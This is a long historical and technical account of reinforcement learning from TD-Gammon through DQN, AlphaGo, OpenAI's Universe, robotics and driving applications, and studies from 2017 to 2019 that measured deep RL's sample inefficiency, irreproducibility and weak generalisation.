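TD learning had another problem that better games or faster computers would not necessarily solve. When a table stores a separate estimate for each situation, changing one leaves the others alone. In function approximation, a network or formula has fewer adjustable numbers than there are situations, so different situations have to share them. An update can then also raise the estimate it was aiming at, so the target moves as the learner tries to reach it.

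The smallest example has two situations and a single weight w. The value estimate is w in the first situation and 2w in the second. The agent always moves from the first to the second and never receives any reward, so the right answer is w = 0. The TD error after this move is 2γw − w, and the update is

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha(2\gamma w - w) = [\,1 + \alpha(2\gamma - 1)\,]\,w$$

If γ is above 0.5, the factor in brackets is greater than 1 and w grows at every update. With γ at 0.9 and α at 0.1, w grows by 8% per update and is about 2,200 times as large after 100 updates. A γ of 0.5 corresponds to an effective horizon of two steps, so almost any agent that plans ahead has a γ above 0.5.

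The trouble arises because the agent learns only from the first situation. If the task ends after the second, again without reward, an update there multiplies w by 1 − 4α and pulls it towards zero. If the agent updates both situations equally often, as it would by following its own path, w shrinks. With γ at 0.9 and a small α, w grows only if the agent updates the first situation more than five times as often as the second. That can happen when an agent learns from another policy's experience or picks its training examples in some other way.

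Three papers from the 1990s showed how general the problem was. In 1995, Justin Boyan and Andrew Moore found that value estimates could diverge on simple tasks when common kinds of function approximation replaced a table. The same year, Leemon Baird constructed an example in which a linear formula could represent the correct values exactly, but the updates still drove its weights to infinity. In 1997, John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy proved that TD(λ) does converge if the formula is linear and the agent learns from each situation as often as its fixed policy visits it. They also gave an example in which TD(λ) diverged with a nonlinear formula.

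Even their positive result allows for large errors on long tasks. The final error can be up to (1−λγ)/(1−γ) times the smallest error the formula could achieve. With λ at 0, this multiple equals the effective horizon, so at γ = 0.99 the error could be 100 times the minimum. With λ at 0.7, the limit falls to about 31 times. These are worst cases, and actual errors may be much smaller.

TD-Gammon had no guarantee of this kind, because its network was nonlinear and its policy kept changing. Tesauro knew this, but he found that training always stabilized in practice. It probably helped that the program learned from positions its own play produced and that every game ended in a real result. Other tasks did not always meet these conditions, and researchers could not tell in advance whether a new application would be stable. DeepMind's DQN later made reinforcement learning with a nonlinear network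 stable enough to learn many video games.

### Options and other hierarchical methods

Many researchers hoped that hierarchy would help with long tasks. A person planning a trip thinks about getting to the airport and catching the plane, not about each footstep or turn of the steering wheel. In hierarchical RL, an agent similarly chooses among skills that each take many steps.

The best-known version came from Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh in 1999. They defined an option as a skill with three parts: the situations in which the agent can start it, the policy it follows while the option runs, and a rule for when to stop. If an option runs for k steps and ends in situation s′, the agent can update its value estimate in one go:

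$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_k + \gamma^k V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

When an agent uses skills that each last k steps, information about a reward travels back k steps at a time instead of one. Exploration also gets easier. If the agent already has suitable ten-step skills and picks between two of them at a time, a 100-step task takes only ten choices, and choosing at random succeeds once in 1,024 tries instead of once in about 10³⁰. Reliability does not improve in the same way, because the agent still has to get all 100 steps right unless its skills can correct errors.

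Both the theory and the demonstrations worked. In one standard example, an agent had to cross a grid of four connected rooms. With ready-made options for reaching each doorway, it could plan a route in a few rounds of calculation, whereas planning in single steps spread information only one square per round. Thomas Dietterich's MAXQ method similarly let a designer divide a task into smaller ones, such as collecting a taxi passenger and then delivering them.

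But in these examples people had supplied the skills or divided up the task, which is often the hard part. Researchers proposed ways for an agent to find its own skills and subgoals, for instance by treating bottlenecks such as doorways as subgoals, but tested them mostly in small artificial worlds. No celebrated result of the period came from an agent that discovered its own skills and used them to master something as complex as backgammon. Researchers could explain clearly how hierarchical methods might make long tasks manageable, but they had no general way to do it.

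### Evidence against a stall

The field made progress in these years, starting with backgammon. Tesauro's *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002) reports that several other programmers had repeated his success and that at least two of their programs also seemed capable of superhuman play.

Researchers also came to understand better why RL was worth using. It had a deserved reputation for being slow, but Barto points out that it was much faster than conventional dynamic programming, which would have had to sweep repeatedly through all 10²⁰ backgammon positions. By his rough calculation, a single sweep would have taken the fastest computers of the day more than 1,000 years. TD-Gammon needed only about a million games because it concentrated on positions that came up in play. TD learning also proved useful in neuroscience, where experiments in the late 1980s and 1990s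 found that dopamine-producing neurons respond to unexpected rewards in a pattern strikingly similar to the TD error.

Elevator control was one of the more practical successes. Robert Crites, a student of Barto's, simulated a ten-storey building with four elevators, a system with more than 10²² possible states. He trained each controller on 60,000 hours of simulated operation, which took four days of computing. The learned policy beat the best conventional methods that he and Barto knew of, but only in simulation. They never approached an elevator company about using it, because Crites took an unrelated job as soon as he finished his doctorate.

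In the 2000s, Andrew Ng, Pieter Abbeel and colleagues went beyond simulation and taught real model helicopters to hover upside down and later to perform flips and rolls. They recorded a human pilot's flights, used the data to build a simulator, and trained or optimised the controller there before flying it. Because this was difficult control of a physical machine, it is the strongest counterexample to the view that RL worked only in games. However, the elevator and helicopter projects each depended on a good simulator and a great deal of expert work on one task, and neither made the next application much easier.

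Participants remembered the period as disappointing. David Silver, a DeepMind researcher, told MIT Technology Review in 2017 that people had thought RL "was a cool idea that didn't really work". He was speaking after his team's success at Go, which may have made the earlier years look worse by comparison. But Pollack and Blair had made a similar judgment in 1998, when they wrote that RL had had limited success in other areas and that TD-Gammon stood alone as a machine that had risen from a minimal starting point to great sophistication. RL did stall after TD-Gammon in the sense used here, since attempts to extend the result to harder games fell well short for many years.

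### Few predictions to score

It is much harder to tell whether anyone had promised more, because the papers on TD-Gammon and the debate that followed contain many hopes but no dates. Tesauro wrote in 1992 that learning from delayed reward could have numerous applications in manufacturing, navigation and financial trading, but he didn't say when or how well it would work. Nobody in that debate named a year by which a TD learner would play master-level chess or Go.

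Some of Tesauro's narrower expectations are easier to check, and they held up well. In 1992 he thought that larger networks, longer training and better input features would make his program stronger, and they did. In 1995 he expected that looking another move ahead would remove many of the program's endgame errors. Version 3.0 added that search the same year, and *TD Gammon* reports an estimated gain of 0.07 to 0.08 points per game over version 2. He also warned, correctly, that chess and Go would be harder for a similar system.

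## 2013 to 2017: Atari, Go and the plans for general agents

The long stall after TD-Gammon ended in 2013, when DeepMind, a small London company, published details of a program that learned to play Atari games from the images on the screen. Google bought the company the following year for more than $500 million, according to MIT Technology Review. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. These results persuaded many people that RL would soon do much more than play games, and some of them wrote down their plans and expectations.

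### How DQN learned to play Atari games

DeepMind's Atari program, the deep Q-network or DQN, combined a neural network with Q-learning, a form of TD learning that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. Q-learning estimates the value of actions as well as situations. Q(s, a) is the return the agent expects if it takes action a in situation s and then always takes the action that looks best. After each step, the agent makes the update

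$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

where a′ stands for the actions available in the new situation s′. Suppose a driver turns left and reaches another junction five minutes later. From there, one road usually takes 12 more minutes and the other takes 20. The driver's estimate for the left turn moves towards 17 minutes, because a sensible driver would take the quicker road.

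TD-Gammon needed the rules of backgammon to work out which position each move would produce. An agent with Q estimates can compare its actions without knowing the rules, which suits video games, where it has only the screen and the score. DQN's network took in the four most recent images and produced one estimate for each joystick action. DQN acted 15 times a second, usually choosing the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one to explore.

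Value estimates in a nonlinear network can run away, as researchers had found in the 1990s. DeepMind used two safeguards:

- **Replay memory.** The program stored its last million steps and trained on random samples of them. Successive images in a game are nearly identical, so learning from them in order would have fitted the network to one part of the game at the expense of the rest. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that performance fell severely without this memory.
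- **Target network.** The program calculated its targets with a frozen copy of the network, which it refreshed every 10,000 updates. An update could then no longer immediately move the target it was aiming at.

Neither safeguard removes the danger. In the earlier example with two situations and a single weight w, a frozen copy would hold the target at 1.8 times the old value of w. The weight would approach that target, but the next refresh would raise the target again, so w would still grow without limit. Replay also adds a risk, because the network learns from experience generated by its older policies. DeepMind found by experiment that DQN was stable enough, but had no guarantee that it would always be stable.

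DeepMind tested DQN on 49 games, using the same settings for each. According to *Nature DQN*, a set of notes on the 2015 paper, DQN beat earlier RL methods on 43 games and reached at least 75% of human level on 29. Random play is scored as 0% and a professional games tester's result as 100%, so if random play earned 10 points and the tester earned 110, a score of 85 would be 75%.

DQN could be applied to many games, but it trained a separate agent from scratch for each one. Each agent practised for the equivalent of about 38 days, compared with about two hours for the human tester. With γ at 0.99, its effective horizon was only 100 actions, or just under seven seconds of play. DQN scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must complete a long series of moves before earning any points.

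### How AlphaGo learned Go

A game of Go typically lasts more than 150 moves, about three times as many as backgammon, and the only reward is the result. DeepMind trained AlphaGo in stages:

1. **Imitation.** A policy network learned to predict experts' moves from about 30 million positions in recorded games. It guessed the right move 57% of the time.
2. **Self-play.** A copy of this network played against earlier versions of itself and adjusted its moves according to whether it won. It eventually beat the imitation network in more than 80% of games.
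3. **Evaluation.** A value network learned to predict the winner from positions in self-play games.
4. **Search.** During a match, AlphaGo looked ahead through possible moves and replies. A policy network picked out the moves worth considering, while the value network and quick simulated games judged the positions they led to.

Each part of AlphaGo's method eased one of the difficulties of long tasks. Imitation reduced the need for exploration, because the program started with sensible moves. The value network helped with credit assignment by evaluating positions long before the end of the game. Search improved reliability, because AlphaGo could rule out many bad moves before playing them. But this kind of search needs an exact simulator, which can be built from the rules of Go but isn't available for most real tasks.

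RL also had a smaller role than AlphaGo's reputation suggests. DeepMind used the imitation network to propose moves during the search, rather than the stronger self-play network, because the imitation network's proposals were more varied and gave better results. Self-play contributed mainly by supplying games for the value network. In October 2017, however, DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games and beat the 2016 version 100 games to none.

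### A forecast that was too pessimistic

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. A year later, MIT Technology Review wrote that most AI researchers had expected computers to need another decade to play as well as an expert. The magazine cited no survey and was writing in hindsight, but at least one Go programmer had given a similar estimate before the match. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs of the time, told Wired in 2014, less than two years before AlphaGo's win, that it might take ten years, though he added that he did not like making predictions.

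Experts in computer Go were therefore far too pessimistic about their own subject, probably because they were judging by the progress of existing programs, which relied on search and had no deep networks to evaluate positions. Few people had promised this result, and it came earlier than expected, so the history of RL is more than a series of broken promises.

### The plans and predictions of 2016 and 2017

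Three months after the match, OpenAI (2016) published its technical goals. The nonprofit was six months old, and its founders wanted to get an off-the-shelf robot to do basic housework, build an agent that could carry out complex tasks described in ordinary language and ask for clarification, and build a single agent that could solve a wide variety of games. These were ambitions more than forecasts, since they had no dates and the founders wrote that current ideas would not be enough for their long-term aim.

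The most ambitious project was OpenAI's *Universe*, released on 5 December 2016. It offered more than a thousand games and browser tasks, which an agent operated as a person would, by looking at the screen and using a virtual keyboard and mouse. In principle, OpenAI could train one agent on anything a person can do with a computer. OpenAI hoped such an agent would use its past experience to master unfamiliar tasks quickly, and called this a major step towards general intelligence. It compared Universe to ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs on which error rates had fallen from 28% in 2010 to 3% in 2016.

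In MIT Technology Review's *New Tool Lets AI Learn to Do Almost Anything on a Computer* (2016), OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, predicted that the project's most important product would be a general-purpose algorithm, which could then be applied to robotics, language and "whatever else". Clark, an OpenAI employee, argued in his newsletter *Import AI* that the field's strategic competition was shifting from fixed datasets to rich environments and computing power. Over the next several years, the biggest advances instead came from models trained on huge fixed collections of text.

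Emma Brunskill, an RL researcher, found Universe exciting but doubted that it would lead to fully general AI. She pointed out that RL agents make many mistakes as they learn, and that a school could not let a million students fail to learn fractions while an agent learned how to teach. OpenAI also said that solving Universe was far beyond the techniques of the time.

MIT Technology Review came closest to making a dated forecast when it included RL in its 2017 list of ten breakthrough technologies. A Robohub repost, *10 breakthrough technologies* (Perlongo, 2017), preserves the line "Availability: 1 to 2 years". That sets a deadline of early 2019 but does not specify what would be available, or to whom. The article discussed self-driving cars, robots that grasp new objects and data-centre cooling, and the magazine expected RL to face its most important tests later in 2017, perhaps on public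 highways.

The plans had very different outcomes, which the table summarises and the following paragraphs explain.

| Plan or prediction | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that applies its experience across games and other software | 2016 | Failed: OpenAI replaced Universe in 2018, and transfer between tasks remained weak |
| An agent that uses web pages with a keyboard and mouse | December 2016 | Late: human-level average on simple tasks in 2022, with millions of demonstrations |
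| An agent that follows complex instructions in ordinary language | June 2016 | By another method: pretrained language models, with RL added later |
| A robot that does basic housework | June 2016 | Failed: OpenAI ended its robotics research in 2020 |
| RL in self-driving cars | Early 2017 | Late, and probably for the most part by other methods |
| RL in data-centre cooling | Early 2017 | Roughly on time, at Google |

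### What became of Universe

Universe did produce some working agents. After an hour of training, one scored +17 on a version of Pong that ran at four times normal speed, where scores range from −21 to +21. People scored −11. OpenAI also trained agents on several racing games. These games reward fast reactions and give frequent feedback, so they lacked the main difficulties of long tasks.

Universe also made learning harder by running programs in real time, so a game carried on while the agent was computing. OpenAI warned users that their agents could not take "thinking breaks". Over the public internet, an agent needed about 150 milliseconds on average to see a change and respond, and the delay varied. Running in real time also limited how fast an agent could gather experience. The 38 days of play that DQN used on one Atari game would have taken 38 days on a single copy of a Universe game,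 or a little over a day on 32 copies running at once.

OpenAI also faced the horizon problem in the online game slither.io, where it let agents act only five times a second because RL algorithms performed poorly when an action's effects came many steps later. With γ at 0.99, five actions a second give an effective horizon of 20 seconds, while 60 actions a second give less than two. The lower rate let an agent look further ahead but slowed its reactions.

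Many environments also had no reward. Of the 1,000 Flash games in the first release, only 100 had a reward function, because OpenAI needed software to read each game's score off the screen. Universe as a whole had a few hundred environments with rewards.

OpenAI later marked Universe as deprecated and directed users to a successor, Gym Retro. It gave no reasons in the notice, but the new design solved Universe's problems with real time and missing rewards. Gym Retro ran old console games on emulators, which advance only when the agent acts and let researchers read the score from the game's memory. The change also meant giving up the idea of an agent that could use any software.

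### The web tasks after Universe

Universe's browser tasks outlasted the platform. *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) described a way to build such tasks by paying people to write questions and record themselves finding the answers on real websites. Universe also included 80 miniature tasks, from clicking a particular button to replying to a message in a simulated email program.

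Even these were hard for an agent that started with no prior knowledge. On a page with 20 things to click, an agent that clicks at random completes a particular sequence of four clicks once in 160,000 tries on average. For a sequence of 12 clicks, the odds are about one in 4 × 10¹⁵. Unlike a person, the agent does not know before its first try that the button marked "Send" sends the email. OpenAI had already found at launch that RL ran into exploration problems on some browser tasks, and that training agents to copy people could solve them.

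Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, tried to narrow the search. Their program extracted rough outlines from each human demonstration, such as "click an email title, click a button marked Forward, type an address, click Send", and the agent explored only actions that fitted an outline. With ten demonstrations, this method succeeded 99% of the time on a four-step email task, compared with 43% for an agent that copied people and then practised with RL. On a 13-step task that involved ticking boxes, the success rates were 84% and 0%. But on a 12-step task that required acting on every matching post in a simulated social network, neither method got above 1%.

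Four years later, a DeepMind team got much further with a simpler method. For *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers*, Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues (2022) collected 2.4 million demonstrations of 104 tasks from an extended version of the miniature set. The demonstrations came from 77 people and took about 6,300 hours. The team trained one agent to copy these people and to earn reward at the same time. Its average score matched the human average, though people did better on a few tasks. Agents trained only by imitation or only by RL did much worse, but the team could do only one training run for each condition.

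Shi and colleagues had also combined imitation with RL in 2017, but their agent learned to copy people first and to earn reward afterwards, and they had only 17 hours of demonstrations. Humphreys and colleagues concluded that the main missing factor had been the amount of human data. This is good evidence that RL helped but could not make up for a lack of prior knowledge. Supplying that knowledge took more than 20,000 demonstrations per task, for things that most people can do without practice.

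Pretrained language models later supplied much of this knowledge without new demonstrations for each task. *DynaWeb* (2026) describes RL for web agents that start from Meta's language model Llama 3.1, further trained on examples of web navigation. *LifeMem* (2026) still tests language-model agents on the extended set of miniature tasks, but treats it as the easier of two web benchmarks. OpenAI also reached much of its goal of an agent that understands language with pretrained language models, and then used RL to improve how they followed instructions. Its founders had correctly predicted in 2016 that this goal would need new learning methods.

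### One agent for many games

After Universe, OpenAI continued to pursue a single agent that could play many games. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) measured how well practice on some levels of the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games helped an agent learn others. This is much easier than transfer between different games, since most of the test levels reused objects and scenery from the training levels.

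The agent could practise each of 11 test levels for a million steps, equivalent to about 18 hours of play. People had two hours to practise on the training levels and one hour on each test level. The scores ran up to about 10,000 for finishing a level quickly:

| Player | Prior practice on other levels | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| People | yes | 7,438 |
| PPO, a standard RL algorithm | yes | 3,128 |
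| PPO | no | 1,489 |
| A script that never looks at the screen | no | 1,904 |

Practice on other levels doubled PPO's score, so some knowledge transferred. The best agent still scored less than half as much as people did, despite playing far more. Without prior practice, PPO scored lower than a simple script that tried out button presses and repeated the sequences that had earned the most.

Looking ahead mattered in the game because reward came from moving right, but one level required the player to go left for part of a detour that takes an average person 20 to 30 seconds. At 15 steps a second and a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, a reward 20 seconds away keeps about 5% of its weight, and one 30 seconds away about 1%. OpenAI's *Gym Retro* (2018) reported more generally that existing algorithms did very well on games that needed quick reactions and gave frequent points, but struggled when rewards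 were sparse or a player had to plan more than a few seconds ahead.

OpenAI wrote that it looked forward to sharing progress on transfer between games over the following year, but its best-known game results came from agents that each specialised in one game. OpenAI also lost interest in the underlying tools. Gym, its standard toolkit for RL experiments, had no maintainer by late 2020, according to the Farama Foundation, which now maintains it. OpenAI archived Gym Retro in May 2026.

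### The Rubik's cube and the end of the robotics team

Work towards the household robot led to a famous demonstration in October 2019, when OpenAI showed a robot hand that could turn the faces of a Rubik's cube until it was solved. The policy had trained in simulation for the equivalent of 13,000 years. OpenAI varied the simulated physics widely during training so that the policy would cope with the real hand. The policy could also recover when experimenters tied some of the hand's fingers together or put a glove on it.

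OpenAI used RL only to learn how to move the cube, while a conventional algorithm worked out which faces to turn. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*, the best system succeeded between 20% and 60% of the time, with the lower figure for the hardest scrambles. These need 26 quarter-turns, so a 20% success rate corresponds to about 94% reliability per turn. That is impressive for such a difficult hand movement, but far from reliable enough for a robot to work unsupervised in a kitchen.

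OpenAI stopped its robotics research in October 2020, but this became public only in July 2021, when co-founder Wojciech Zaremba mentioned it on a podcast. Some later accounts, including one in The Robot Report, therefore date the closure to 2021. Zaremba said a lack of data was limiting the work. The team had believed it could achieve a great deal with RL and self-generated data, but he now thought pretraining was a far more efficient way to make a model more capable. He said he still believed in the approach and would probably have continued if OpenAI had been a robotics company.

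The closure is therefore evidence about OpenAI's priorities as well as about RL. OpenAI did not produce a household robot, but it stopped trying after about four years because language offered faster progress. It returned to robotics in 2024. Wodecki (2024), in *OpenAI Revives Robotics Projects Following 2021 Shutdown*, reports that it was hiring engineers to train language models that could also process images and other data, for use in partners' robots.

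### Driving and data-centre cooling

The 2017 prediction about driving was based mostly on a simulation. Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes vehicle safety systems, had shown simulated cars that learned to merge across a four-lane highway. It planned to test the software on real cars with BMW and Intel later that year. MIT Technology Review reported that Google and Uber were also testing RL for their vehicles. In the same article, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, warned that the method needed huge amounts of data and that many of its successes came from relentless practice in simulation.

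RL reached real cars within two years, but on a small scale. In 2018 the British start-up Wayve trained a car to follow a lane on a quiet road with less than half an hour of practice, a much simpler task than merging in heavy traffic. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Its researchers had described a driving network in 2018 that learned by imitating people, and in 2022 they reported that adding RL in simulation reduced failures in difficult situations. Companies disclose little about the software in their cars, so it is hard to tell how much RL contributes. The published work suggests that RL came later than the magazine expected and was added to imitation.

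The prediction about cooling was more accurate. In 2016 DeepMind announced that its software had cut the energy used for cooling at a Google data centre by up to 40%, by recommending settings to the operators. Two years later, Google let a newer version control the cooling in several data centres directly, with reported average savings of about 30%. These are the companies' own figures, but the results came within the predicted one to two years.

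It is less clear that this was a success for RL. DeepMind described networks that learned from past records to predict how each possible action would affect energy use. The system then chose the best safe action. That is closer to learning from right answers than to trial and error. The task was also unusually well suited to this approach, because Google had years of sensor data, the system made a decision every five minutes, and its effect on energy use was easy to measure. A 2022 trial of RL in two commercial buildings reported smaller savings of about 9% and 13%.

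### Karpathy's judgment in hindsight

In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), Patel interviewed Karpathy, who had worked at OpenAI in its first years, helped create Universe and co-authored *World of Bits*. Karpathy called the field's years of RL on games, including OpenAI's early work, "a misstep". He said he had always doubted that games would lead to general intelligence and had wanted an agent that could do office work. But he was just as critical of his own web project, which he called "way too early" because agents that pressed keys at random found too little reward to learn from, and researchers needed to build language models first.

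He gave this account almost nine years later, when everyone knew that language models had worked, so it has the usual weaknesses of hindsight. Still, his choice of project supports his claim that he preferred office work to games, and he had little to gain from calling that project a mistake. Documents from the time also support his explanation. OpenAI wrote in 2016 that agents failed to carry experience from one task to the next, and it was already using human demonstrations where exploration failed.

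The results on the web tasks complicate his claim that language models had to come first. Humphreys and colleagues matched people's average score without a pretrained language model, though only on simple tasks and with a very large number of demonstrations. Agents needed prior knowledge, and language models turned out to be a much easier and broader source of it.

In the interview, Patel objected that animals learn about the world without labels or language, so perhaps an agent should too. He associated this objection with Richard Sutton, who still favours learning from experience. Karpathy replied that evolution gives animals a great deal before they are born, and that a zebra can run within minutes of birth. On this view, animals were never a good comparison for an agent that learns from nothing.

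The word "misstep" is harder to justify as a judgment of what researchers should have done. In 2016 nobody had a language model that could serve as the basis for such an agent, and OpenAI published its first GPT model only in 2018. The work on games also proved useful in other ways. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used Atari games and simulated robots to test a way of learning rewards from people's preferences, and OpenAI later used that approach, together with PPO, to train language models to follow instructions.

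## 2017 to 2019: researchers measure what deep reinforcement learning could not do

Karpathy criticised RL on games with years of hindsight, but other researchers measured deep RL's weaknesses while enthusiasm for it was still growing. Irpan's essay of February 2018 collected many of their findings. Irpan, who was then using deep RL in robotics, wrote that when people asked him whether RL could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't, and that he thought this was right at least 70% of the time. That figure was a guess, but the papers he cited, and others that soon followed, contain careful measurements.

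### How much practice Atari games took

By 2017 several groups had published fixes for different weaknesses of DQN, DeepMind's Atari program. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combined six of these fixes in one agent and tested it on 57 Atari games. Prioritised replay and multi-step learning mattered most. The first makes the agent practise more often on the past steps where its value estimates were furthest off. The second corrects each estimate with the rewards from the next three steps instead of one, so information about a reward reaches the estimates for earlier steps faster.

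The table shows each agent's median score across the games, with human level as 100%. The final scores come from Hessel and colleagues, and Irpan read the amounts of practice off their chart.

| Agent | Final median score | Frames needed for a median of 100% | The same in hours of play |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | 79% | not reached in 200 million | more than 926 |
| Distributional DQN (2017) | 164% | about 70 million | 324 |
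| Rainbow (2017) | 223% | about 18 million | 83 |

Rainbow needed 83 hours of play on each game to reach a human-level median, and was still below human level on about half the games. Irpan remarked that most people learn an Atari game within a few minutes. However, the playing time needed had fallen nearly fourfold within a year.

A program can also practice a video game faster than real time. A full run of 200 million frames took about ten days on one graphics processor, compared with 39 days at normal playing speed. A physical robot gains experience only in real time, which is why Irpan thought sample efficiency mattered for most real-world uses.

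The scores also depended on where a game started. When Hessel and colleagues started the agents from positions human players had reached, Rainbow's median score fell from 223% to 153% and DQN's from 79% to 68%. The agents had partly adapted to the situations their own play usually produced.

### The same algorithm with different results

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) tested whether published results were reliable enough to compare. They used simulated robots from a standard set of movement tasks, such as the two-legged HalfCheetah, which has to run, and the one-legged Hopper.

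"Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters" (2017) describes ten runs of TRPO, a widely used algorithm, on HalfCheetah. The runs differed only in their random seed, a number that fixes a program's random choices, such as the network's initial weights. When the runs were averaged in two groups of five, the averages looked like the results of different algorithms. A standard statistical test put the probability of a gap that large arising by chance at about 1 in 600 (p = 0.0016). Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so this split may have been unusually lopsided. But it shows how easily someone who selects runs, even innocently, could report an improvement that does not exist.

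Henderson and colleagues listed seven earlier papers, two of which reported only the best few runs. This can hide failures. Suppose an algorithm has a 30% chance of failing on each run. If its developers run it ten times and report the best five, they will show no failures about 95% of the time.

The other papers on the list reported between three and nine runs. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) recommends using more. If one algorithm is better than another by one standard deviation (about how far a typical run differs from the average), a standard statistical test with five runs of each would detect the difference less than a third of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 17 runs of each.

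Seemingly minor choices by programmers also had large effects:

- **Network size.** PPO scored 2,790 on Hopper with a small policy network and 61 with a larger one that other researchers commonly used. The larger network probably needed other settings to match.
- **Code.** Three published versions of TRPO scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah with nominally the same settings. The versions differed in details that papers often leave out.
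- **Reward scale.** Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy is best, just as measuring a drive in seconds instead of minutes does not change the fastest route. Yet an algorithm called DDPG failed to learn HalfCheetah when the experimenters multiplied rewards by less than 0.01.
- **Choice of task.** DDPG scored 5,037 on HalfCheetah and TRPO 1,255. On Swimmer, another robot, TRPO scored 214 and DDPG 31. A paper that tested only one of these tasks could have declared either algorithm the winner.

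When Irpan joined Google Brain, he expected to reproduce one published algorithm in two or three weeks. It took him six weeks, even though he could ask its lead author for help. After he had fixed all the bugs, three in ten of his runs on the pendulum task still failed.

Later work confirmed the problem and explained part of it. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) reports more than 250,000 experiments on the choices made in building on-policy algorithms. It also cites a finding by Engstrom and colleagues that details of the code, rather than the published idea, accounted for most of PPO's advantage over TRPO. Results still vary between seeds. In *GzDRL* (2026), five PPO runs on a simulated hovering task coincided when they shared a seed but spread widely when each had its own.

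### Random search and other simple rivals

These comparisons were all between deep RL algorithms. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, asked whether the movement tasks needed deep RL at all. Their policy had no neural network. It was a table of numbers, M, that turned the robot's measurements into commands by multiplying and adding. They trained it as follows:

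1. Choose a random set of small changes to M, written δ.
2. Let the robot run once with the changes added and once with them subtracted.
3. Repeat this for many random choices of δ, then move M towards the changes that earned more reward.

In the full version the update is

$$M \leftarrow M + \frac{\alpha}{b\,\sigma_R}\sum_{k=1}^{b}\,(r_k^{+} - r_k^{-})\,\delta_k$$

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the total rewards of the two runs for one δ, b is the number of choices of δ that the method keeps because they produced the highest rewards, and α sets the size of the step. Dividing by σ, the standard deviation of those rewards, stops the steps from growing as the rewards do. Like Pollack and Blair's hill-climbing in backgammon, this method makes no attempt to work out which action earned the reward.

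It nevertheless did well. The table shows the best average reward within a million simulated steps.

| Task | Random search | PPO | TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 361 | about 110 | about 120 |
| Hopper | 3,047 | about 2,300 | about 2,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,345 | about 1,900 | about 0 |
| Walker2d | 894 | about 3,500 | about 1,000 |

Deep RL still beat random search on some tasks. PPO was far better on Walker2d, a two-legged walker, and a newer deep RL algorithm, SAC, scored more than twice as high on HalfCheetah after ten million steps. Mania and colleagues took the deep RL figures from other papers' charts, and they tuned their own method on the same three seeds they used for the comparison. They then ran it with 100 new seeds, more than most deep RL researchers could manage. Random search proved unreliable too, succeeding about 70% of the time on most tasks but only 20% on Walker2d.

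Mania and colleagues also found a flaw in the tasks. The simulated humanoid earned 5 points for every step on which it stayed upright, so it could earn almost 5,000 points by standing still for 1,000 steps. Other researchers had used scores of 2,500 and 5,280 as evidence of successful learning. Mania and colleagues raised the threshold for success to 6,000 and removed the bonus during training, because otherwise their method learned to stand still.

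Researchers had described the humanoid as one of the most challenging control problems they could solve, but random search solved it with a policy that had no neural network. High scores on such tasks were therefore weak evidence that deep RL was ready for harder ones. The experiment does not show that random search could match deep RL at Atari or Go.

Irpan gave examples of methods that worked better than deep RL. In 2012 another team had controlled similar simulated robots by planning their movements in near real time, without any training. A standard search method also easily outscored DQN on Atari games. Irpan admitted that these comparisons were unfair, because only the planners could query an exact simulator. But that unfairness doesn't matter to someone who has a simulator and only wants a working controller.

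### New levels of the same game

Most of these experiments tested agents on the tasks they had practised. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built CoinRun to test agents on new ones (*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). CoinRun is a simple platform game that generates as many levels as an experimenter wants. The player starts on the left, avoids obstacles and earns a reward only by reaching a coin on the far right. A perfect player reaches it in 50 to 500 steps.

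The researchers trained eight agents on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and a ninth on an unlimited supply. Each agent trained for 256 million steps, and the researchers then measured its success on levels it had never seen. They repeated the experiment five times. Agents with fewer than 4,000 training levels did substantially worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000. The ninth agent, which trained on about two million different levels, did best.

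By comparison, an agent with 100 levels would have played each one roughly 20,000 times, so it had ample opportunity to memorise them. People who have mastered ten levels of a game can usually play the eleventh. This was also an easy test, because the same program generated the training and test levels. OpenAI's experiments with *Sonic* had already shown weak transfer between levels that people had designed.

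Fairly ordinary changes improved performance on new levels. A larger network did better with every size of training set, and adding random actions during training helped more than the standard methods for preventing memorisation. Deep RL could therefore learn skills that carried over to new levels, but it needed far more variety in training than researchers had usually provided.

Agents that learned by playing each other could be just as narrow. Irpan described a laser-tag experiment that trained five pairs of players, each pair with a different random seed. The players competed well against their training partners but poorly against players from the other pairs.

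### How successes came to look typical

Irpan argued that the field was optimistic partly because of what researchers published. In his experience, people who tried deep RL after seeing its recent successes always underestimated its difficulty.

Unpublished failures can mislead readers even when every paper is honest. If ten groups each test an idea that makes no difference, comparing five runs with it against five without it, about five groups will see an improvement by chance. If only those five publish, readers will see no failures and an average gain of about half the standard deviation between runs. Something like this may have happened in practice. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* describes work by Tucker and colleagues, who traced the apparent gains from one new method to details of its code.

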